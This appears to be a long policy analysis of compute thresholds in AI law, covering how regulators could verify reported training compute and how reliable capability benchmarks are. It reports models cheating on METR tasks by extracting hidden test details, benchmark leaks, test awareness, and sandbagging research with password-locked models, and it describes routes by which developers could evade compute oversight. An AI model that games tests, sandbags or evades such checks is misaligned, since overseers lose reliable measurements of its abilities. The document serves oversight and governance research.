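The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *The sample efficiency black hole*, thinks distillation explains why open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He argues that better data has driven most recent progress, and that competitors can extract this data by querying a public model but can't easily copy its training tricks. Human experts supply a growing share of the data by writing examples and grading answers. Companies pay billions of dollars a year for this work, which improves their models but isn't counted in training compute.

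If Dwarkesh is right, a compute threshold could still identify the first model to reach a dangerous capability, but it would miss the copies that followed a few months later. Identifying the first model may be enough for a law meant to give early warning, but a law meant to keep the capability away from criminals would need another way to cover the copies.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In early 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note quoted by Willison (2025). At $145 million for 10^26 FLOP, a $30 million run would use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger.

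On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a post on X that most of the Claude models released that year, including models that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, in many cases far less. He credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms. 机器之心 and IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* both report his statement.

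The statement is the strongest evidence yet that a threshold of 10^26 misses some of the most capable models. Under the three state definitions, a Claude model trained with less compute than that is not a frontier model. But the statement doesn't give the training compute for any model, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular release used 2 × 10^25 or 9 × 10^25.

It also gives no accounting method. Suppose a model used 6 × 10^25 FLOP in its first training run and 5 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning. A company that counted only the first run would truthfully report less than 10^26, but the total under California's definition would be 1.1 × 10^26. McCandlish may well have used the legal definition, but the reports of his post do not show whether he did. It is also unclear whether to count the compute used for synthetic data and distillation.

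Anthropic has interests on both sides of this question, which are reasons to take the claim seriously without treating it as a measurement. Since June it has asked for a threshold of 10^25, and evidence that 10^26 is too high supports its case. But McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes it trains more efficiently, and he says that publishing the information puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

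One of McCandlish's examples is harder to assess. He said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the July attack on Hugging Face outside regulation. OpenAI's models carried out that attack, but he also said that Anthropic does not know how much total compute other developers use in training. IT之家's account does not explain how he reconciled the two statements.

Kaplan goes further, according to 机器之心's account of his essay. He thinks a developer that didn't limit its own pace could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP on any single run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Consistent with this, Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, even though most of its models stay below the threshold. A company's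 total compute could therefore remain a good guide to its progress even after the compute used for each model no longer is.

If most frontier models used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the state laws' main problem is a threshold that is too high, which legislators could fix by lowering it. If equally capable models used anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a lower threshold would make the laws cover many more harmless models for every additional dangerous one. McCandlish's statement fits both possibilities.

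### The data that would settle the question

Developers could settle most of this question by publishing training compute totals for all their recent models under one counting rule. They would need to give separate figures for the initial training run, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and name any teacher models. Evaluators would then test every model with the same tools and at several fixed inference budgets, since models with similar scores could have very different running costs.

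The most useful comparison would be among models released within the same six months, because pooling models from several years mixes the effect of compute with that of better methods. If models with more compute were consistently more capable within each period, a threshold would still work as a filter as long as someone kept lowering it. Changing the threshold would not help if compute were only weakly related to skill in hacking or biology. The number of dangerous models below the threshold would be more informative than the average correlation, because the law would not cover those models.

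Controlled experiments could separate the causes. A company could train models of several sizes with its 2023 methods and again with its 2026 methods, then test how much compute each method needed to reach the same capability. It could repeat the comparison with and without reinforcement learning or a teacher model. This would show whether efficiency gains at small scale carry over to large runs, which the published estimates cannot show. Only a final check would need full-size runs.

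Some of the data already exists. Anthropic let METR study its internal records between August and October 2026. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's summary, these records included training compute by area and test scores for unreleased models. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence before publication. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. A table of only each model's date, total operations and test scores would reveal much less about Anthropic's methods, but would be enough to calculate the correlation between compute and test scores for its models.

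## Can an outsider check reported compute?

A published table of training compute would be only as reliable as the companies' own counts. For example, nobody outside Anthropic appears to have measured whether most of its 2026 models really used less than 10^26 FLOP, although METR has read some of the company's internal records.

Ansari finds that regulators in the EU, the United States and the UK also lack an independent technical way to confirm that a reported total is accurate, that a developer has disclosed all its large runs, or that it has not used a loophole. Each of these checks needs different evidence. A regulator can compare a reported total with the developer's records, but those records may not reveal a run that the developer left out. An accurate total can also be misleadingly low if the developer arranged the work to suit the counting rules.

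### What the EU has asked for

There is no public sign that the European Commission's AI Office has audited any provider's training compute total. The Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients. Neither article mentions training compute.

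The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation that includes the compute used in training. The European Commission can demand this documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance, and it can fine a provider for a false or incomplete answer. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model, but testing what the model can do would not show how much compute was used to train it.

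Employees may know about a training run that the documents omit. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel through which engineers, contractors and compliance staff can report a model provider to the AI Office. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain about its provider.

### How a developer could stay below a threshold

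A developer could split its work among several runs, cloud accounts or companies so that each part looks too small to report, as bank customers sometimes do with deposits. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train BLOOM, an open model from 2022, could appear as 58 separate jobs of 10^22. Each cloud provider would see only a small customer, but a regulator with every provider's records could still add up the parts.

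Training a model on another model's outputs can reduce the compute that legally counts toward its total. A company could train a large teacher model, keep it for internal use and sell only a small student model. The student's EU total leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. This would work less well in California, where training a teacher above 10^26 FLOP appears to make the company a frontier developer even if it never releases that model.

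A developer could also label training work as inference. Generating synthetic data can take more compute than training on it, so leaving it out could hide most of the compute. A sensor cannot detect this, because the chips are running inference when they generate the data. The regulator has to find out whether the output was used for training.

### Training spread over many small sites

Chips in a large training run normally exchange data constantly, so developers put them in one place, where outsiders can find them. Newer methods need much less communication because each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then sends the other sites a compressed summary of what changed. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) uses simulations to test whether a developer could use such methods to train a large model on sites too small for regulators to monitor.

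In the simulation, no site has more computing power than 16 H100s, the level at which monitoring would begin under the model treaty from MIRI, where Rahman works. The sites communicate over ordinary broadband for about two years. The simulator calculates how many operations the chips perform, then deducts for the training efficiency lost when the copies drift apart and the summaries leave out detail. It also deducts for model size, because a small site can hold only a small model, which the developer has to train on far more text than is efficient.

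| Compute after the first deduction (FLOP) | Cost of hardware | Compute after both deductions (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 1.0 × 10^25 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25, as for Llama 3.1 405B | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 1.0 × 10^26 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Distributed training costs about three times as much as single-site training at 10^25 FLOP, and the ratio rises steeply above that. A developer who spent $3.8 billion on distributed training would get a model no better than one trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at a single site. Renting chips for the single-site run would cost about $30 million, assuming 10^26 FLOP costs $145 million. Even allowing for the resale value of the hardware, no sensible company would spend that much more to avoid California's reporting duties, which carry penalties of up to $1 million per violation. However,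 a distributed run just above MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would need only $1.6 million of hardware and lose little quality. Distributed training is therefore a much bigger problem for a strict treaty than for the current state laws.

These estimates extrapolate a long way. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, but some simulated runs use up to 250 times as many. The simulation also assumes that the developer never runs out of new training text.

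The two-year duration is generous too. Rahman chose it for a world in which a treaty has slowed progress. In today's market, a run longer than about four and a half months would lose out to one that started later with better chips and methods. Rahman maintains that six-month runs would still exceed the thresholds by wide margins, but the same chips do only a quarter as much work in six months as in two years, so the $31 million of hardware would fall short of 10^25 FLOP. However, the legal thresholds count operations before any deduction for inefficiency. The two-year run in that row involves about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, so crossing the EU threshold would cost less than the table suggests.

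Rahman recommends several countermeasures:

- A chip registry, with checks on each chip's location, would make it harder to gather enough hardware unnoticed. Rahman rates it highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against states.
- Whistleblower rewards would exploit the number of people needed to install and maintain many sites. The US securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 percent of any resulting penalty, and the Senate has passed a bill that would apply this model to chip smuggling. Rewards would do little against a state that runs its own secret programme.
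- A memory threshold would require registration of any site with more accelerator memory than 16 H100s have (1,280 gigabytes). Without it, a site could stay below a limit on arithmetic and still hold a large model. Rahman estimates that it would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 run by about half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.
- Financial investigators could look for large undeclared purchases of chips, and inspectors could visit suspected sites at short notice. An order worth hundreds of millions of dollars is much easier to notice than one worth $1.6 million.

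Rahman advises against capping internet speeds because that would burden everyone. Rahman also expects little from monitoring internet traffic, since most of it is encrypted and the volumes might not stand out.

### Billing records and chip inventories

Cloud companies already record how many chip-hours each customer uses, and on which chips. A regulator can multiply the chip-hours by the chips' peak speed to find the most operations they could have performed. For example, 5,000 H100s could perform at most about 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, even at their 8-bit peak. If those were a developer's only chips, the regulator could accept its claim to have stayed below 10^26 FLOP in that period. With 50,000 chips, the maximum would be ten times higher, so the regulator would also need to know what the chips were doing.

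Checking reported compute against a cloud provider's records works only if those records are complete, and the provider cannot see chips that its customer owns or rents elsewhere. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. Providers would still have to share information to catch a developer that used several of them.

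Chips that nobody declares are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced most frontier AI chips to an owner but only 15 percent to a specific building, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Its search covered only large, visible sites, so a fuller search would find more.

Satellites can reliably identify data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of their size. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above that level and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100s the cooling equipment resembles a hotel's or a hospital's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. If the owner actively hides the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The 10,000-H100 threshold comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able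 to find smaller sites.

### Power and network measurements

Electricity meter readings can also put an upper bound on how much computing a site could have done. If each H100 accounts for about one kilowatt and runs at 40 percent utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 gigawatt-hours. The regulator needs to know the type of chip, because newer chips do more operations with the same energy.

A faster meter may be able to distinguish training from inference. During training, the chips draw a lot of power while they calculate together, then less while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Inference has no such regular rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method from sonar to follow the training rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, the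 method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, using five-minute recordings and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

A 1 percent false-alarm rate per five-minute reading would mean about three false alarms a day at an innocent site, so an inspector would need to combine many readings. The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute readings. Over a full day, their method still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. In small-scale training, disguised runs needed roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same prediction error. But all the power data was simulated, and other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm would trigger the detector.

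In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a similar idea on real hardware, with a sensor around the cable that supplies power to a chip. A statistical model learned what permitted work looks like and flagged anything different. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If separate sensors on 10,000 chips gave false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get more than 1,000 an hour, although one event is a poor basis for estimating a rate. If the operator secretly trains an AI system while the statistical model is learning what permitted work looks like, the statistical model can miss later training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the learning period.

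Network equipment can record the data that enters and leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures this traffic in a way both the operator and the inspector can trust, so they can later check the operator's claims against it. The design does not address undeclared computers, which an operator would leave unconnected to the gateway.

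### Re-running parts of the training

Meters can suggest that training took place, but they can't show which model it produced or what data went into it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that could:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory and computes a hash, a short code that changes if the weights change.
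2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights.
3. Inspectors collect the hashes from a random sample of chips and ask for the transcript that matches each one.
4. The two sides re-run parts of the training on computers they both trust, to confirm that the transcript really leads to those weights.
5. Governments track new chips from the factory, so that a developer cannot build up a secret stock.

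If a developer left a run out of its transcripts, some snapshots would match no transcript. If the hidden run used 1 percent of the company's chips, a random sample of 300 chips would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one chip used in that run, so inspectors would not need to examine the whole data centre. Re-running 1 percent of a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $1.5 million, which a regulator could reasonably require the developer to pay.

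To check a training run by repeating it, inspectors have to start from a saved copy of the model and process the same data in the same order. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two honest runs with different random starting weights end with different, equally valid models. *OVIG* (2026) lists the records inspectors need, including the random choices, the number formats and the internal state of the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Small differences in arithmetic between machines can still change the result slightly, so inspectors need a tolerance wide enough to accept honest results but narrow enough to reject a forged transcript.

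Shavit presents the scheme as a high-level design with unsolved problems. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already on the market in 2023, many without the necessary security features. The scheme would also be harder to apply to synthetic data, because the weights do not change while a model generates text. The snapshots would look the same whether the text went to customers or into the next training run.

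### Counting operations on the chip

A secure counter inside each chip would measure compute more directly. The H100 already has performance counters that track floating-point operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and a chip's owner may be able to tamper with them. Ansari describes two stronger designs. One spreads up to 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, using less than 1 percent of its transistors, and stops the chip when its authorised allowance runs out. The other puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Nobody has published a working prototype of either design.

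Even a perfect counter would not produce the legal total, because it would not show which model an operation contributed to or whether the operation belonged to an evaluation that the EU rules exclude. Dean and Larsen hope that audits of computing by purpose could be accurate to about 6 percent, but these audits would also need job records.

Some chips can certify what software they run. The H100 has a secure area that could in principle prove to a regulator that a particular program ran, without revealing the model. The versions Ansari reviewed do not work across many chips, so they cannot certify a large training run.

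Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms in April 2026. The table shows the ones most relevant to checking compute.

| Ansari's rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; coarse power monitoring; recognising training when the operator cooperates; on-site inspection |
| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers; chip registries; software that verifies a chip's location; recognising disguised training |
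| Needs research and development | Secure counters on chips; proof of training from transcripts; certifying a large workload |
| Speculative | Cryptographic approval of each training run by several governments |

The ratings are Ansari's own judgement of the published literature, and classified work may be further ahead. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If chip makers began now, the mechanisms would be widespread enough in mid-2032 at the earliest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for chips that automatically enforce a limit on training, with 10^25 FLOP as a possible initial ceiling, but concedes that not all the hardware mechanisms are ready to deploy.

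### How accurate does a check have to be?

A regulator often needs only a rough figure. Suppose it estimates from billing records that training a model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The true total is then between 1.5 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26. The regulator needs a detailed audit only when an estimate is close to a threshold, and it can carry out that audit with documents and inspections available today.

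Enforcing a treaty that bans large training runs requires detecting undeclared sites. How hard that is depends heavily on the compute ceiling, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each level at 40 percent utilisation.

| Hidden site | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
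|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |

Inspectors enforcing a treaty ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would mainly have to find very large sites, which are hard to conceal. If the ceiling were 10^24 FLOP, a site with 1,000 H100s could exceed it in a month, and satellites would probably not notice the site.

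A missed violation, like a badly chosen threshold, is harder to correct under a treaty than under a reporting law. Barnett argues that once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, other countries may never be able to verify that every copy is gone. He accepts that rules based on liability or company reporting can work with much less monitoring. Rival states that did not trust a treaty's monitoring could switch off their AI chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it, but they would then also lose the use of their existing models.

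## Can capability scores be trusted?

A regulator can test a model without seeing the developer's training records, so capability scores avoid many of the problems of checking reported compute. But in 2026, auditors found serious errors in several leading tests. The same model could also get very different scores depending on the software around it or how the testers treated cheating.

### Faulty and leaked tests

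SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model reads a description of a fault and writes a fix, which must pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that the description did not mention. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

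The 59.4 percent figure applies only to the problems that OpenAI picked because o3 struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent. The slowdown in scores that prompted the audit may therefore have come largely from the test.

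Leaks, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about six percentage points to its score. In one case its reasoning referred to the project's release notes, which contained the missing detail. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three reproduced details of some original fixes or descriptions, and Gemini did so for one problem when given only its ID.

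OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers put the figure at 34.1 percent. Some tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, and others had tests that accepted incomplete ones. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, so models must have passed some of the broken tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

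Private tests can also contain errors. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, most of which Epoch AI keeps unpublished. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected edition released in June fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original set.

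backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that correcting the benchmark raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. A legal threshold set at a fixed score would therefore have covered more models after the correction, even though the models had not changed. A rule covering the five highest-scoring models would have been much less affected by the errors.

### The software around the model

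ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules by playing. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received very different scores on the same private games under two harnesses, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

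| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness made more difference than changing the reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness with maximum effort. More reasoning did not always help. On the Standard harness, Astra scored half as high at low effort as it did with none, so a tester who tried a single setting could easily have underestimated the model.

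OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 percent with the two settings OpenAI uses in its own products. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but it fairly points out that customers use the model with those settings.

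Comparisons that leave out the harness can badly mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, still eight times Sol's score.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with software built for that model. A safety regulator should care more about the second score, since a criminal would use whichever software worked best.

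### Cheating

In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted source code that described the expected answer.

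METR calculated the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, under three scoring rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest figure is close to the result for the older Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The standard rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting these attempts as successes treats finding a loophole as equal to doing the work. Discarding them left METR with no data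 for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the general trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement.

A regulator concerned about hacking should not simply fail a model for exploiting a bug in the test environment. Finding and exploiting bugs is a hacking skill, so a model could score low on a programming test because it is good at hacking.

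Testers can fix the loophole and rerun the task, which is better than choosing among the three rules but takes time. They can also state the task's rules more clearly, since METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats.

### Tests without enough hard tasks

To find the limit of a model's ability, testers need tasks that it fails. METR's January 2026 update expanded its set to 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a skilled person eight hours or more. If a model solved half of those 31, its true success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit.

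METR is also unsure how long its tasks take people. Its March 2026 analysis suggests that correcting for this could reduce the leading models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

Several other tests can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench. A much more capable successor could barely score higher. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that this is a growing problem in measuring the skills used in AI research.

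The remedy is to write harder tasks, but long ones require a lot of human labor. If three people each attempted 30 80-hour tasks, they would spend 7,200 hours in total, or more than three and a half years of full-time work for one person. By the time they finished, new models might already be able to do most of the tasks.

Tests also favour tasks with clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. Real work is messier, so a high score can overstate how useful a model is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks. On METR's curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would complete about 81 percent of three-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such figures to argue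 that test-based horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do on real research tasks.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capability index. The result should worry a public buyer more than a safety regulator. Many cyberattacks are more like a test than office work is, in that they give a clear sign of success, such as a working password.

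### Test awareness and deliberate underperformance

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. The International AI Safety Report, a review by about 100 experts, warned in February 2026 that this makes pre-release testing harder, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a model was aligned because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

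Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises the results. In one study, increasing or reducing test awareness changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing a model's statements about being tested had at most a small effect on its answers.

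Testers can make tests look more like real use. If they have access to a model's internals, they can also try to suppress its awareness that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activations and got it to behave during a test as it did with real users.

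The bigger worry for capability scores is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied whether testers could detect it. A red team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. It trained two to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the testers. A blue team of three or four testers then had to work out which models were sandbagging.

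In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and wrongly accusing all three honest models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two models correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from flipping a coin for each model.

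More encouragingly for regulators, training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model in the experiment. This training was a poor way to detect sandbagging because it sometimes improved the honest models too. But a regulator that wants to know how capable a model can become can use the score after training without knowing why the first score was low.

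This method requires permission to train the model and a correct answer to train it on. Taylor and colleagues took their answers from a stronger model. A frontier model would have no stronger model to draw on, so testers would need human experts to supply the answers. Training on a different test did not work. The method may also be less effective outside the laboratory, because a model that decides for itself to underperform could be harder to correct than one with a password. The experiment used only ten models across the trial and final games and a single blue team, so it cannot show how often testers would succeed.

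Psychologists have a simpler check for patients who exaggerate memory problems. Someone who knows none of the answers on a multiple-choice test will score at about chance, so a much lower score suggests that the person is avoiding the right answers. With 100 questions and four options each, a guesser would get 10 or fewer right less than once in a thousand attempts. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested this check on small language models instructed to underperform. It did not work, because the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. The check would also miss a model that imitated a weaker one, the strategy hardest to detect in the auditing game.

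### Pressure to score high and to score low

Developers have commercial reasons to report high scores. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gave the 99.9 percent result on ARC-AGI-3, which came from the more favourable harness. But if crossing a legal capability threshold means extra audits or a delayed release, a developer gains from scoring just below it.

A developer could lower a model's score without falsifying anything, by giving the model fewer tokens, using a basic harness or spending less time improving the prompts. A dishonest developer could also train the model to fail particular tests unless a user supplied a password, as the red team did. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests.

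A company's incentive to advertise high scores can partly check its incentive to give regulators low ones. If a company advertised a high score in programming but gave the regulator a low one, the regulator could ask it to repeat the official test with the harness it used for marketing. This would work less well for biological weapons, because no company wants to advertise a high score there.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

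A model that breaks into a realistic network under fair conditions has shown that it can, but a failure could result from a lack of ability, a poor harness (the software that connects the model to its tools), a low token limit, a refusal or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The reliability of a negative result therefore depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the model's best performance.

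Suppose that before testing, a regulator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a dangerous skill. Its testers detect the skill 60 percent of the time when a model has it, and mistakenly report it 5 percent of the time when a model does not. A positive result raises the probability to 92 percent. A negative result lowers it only to 30 percent, which is far too high to call the model safe. If better elicitation let the testers detect the skill 95 percent of the time, a negative result would lower the probability to 5 percent.

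The number of attempts also matters, because ten failures out of ten are consistent with a true success rate as high as 26 percent. A report that a model failed should therefore give the number of attempts, the token limit, the tools and the time testers spent on elicitation.

Positive results can also be wrong if the answers leaked or the model cheated, but testers can usually check a success by reading the transcript or repeating the task with new details. It is harder to confirm that a model lacks a capability, because a better method of elicitation might still succeed after any number of failures.

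### How well the remedies work

Defenders of capability testing have good answers to many of these problems, though each remedy works only on some of the errors.

Private test sets reduce leaks, but they make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. They may not be completely private either. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, as Epoch AI discloses.

Independent replication shows whether a developer ran a test properly. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reproduced OpenAI's reported GPT-5.4 results. OpenAI later found that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, which the replication could not have revealed because it used the same tasks.

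Pooling several tests reduces errors that are independent of one another. If nine tests each have a typical error of six points, and those errors are independent, their average has a typical error of two points. Pooling doesn't reduce errors that the tests share, such as those that arise because all the tests include too many tidy tasks or because the model underperforms on all of them.

Internal access lets testers examine models that the public has not seen. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic's internal records estimated that the company's models had recently been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on its own capability index, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier estimate that excluded the newest unreleased models was 1.7. But because of Anthropic's redactions, the public has to rely on METR's judgement. In the GPT-5.6 Sol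 evaluation, OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

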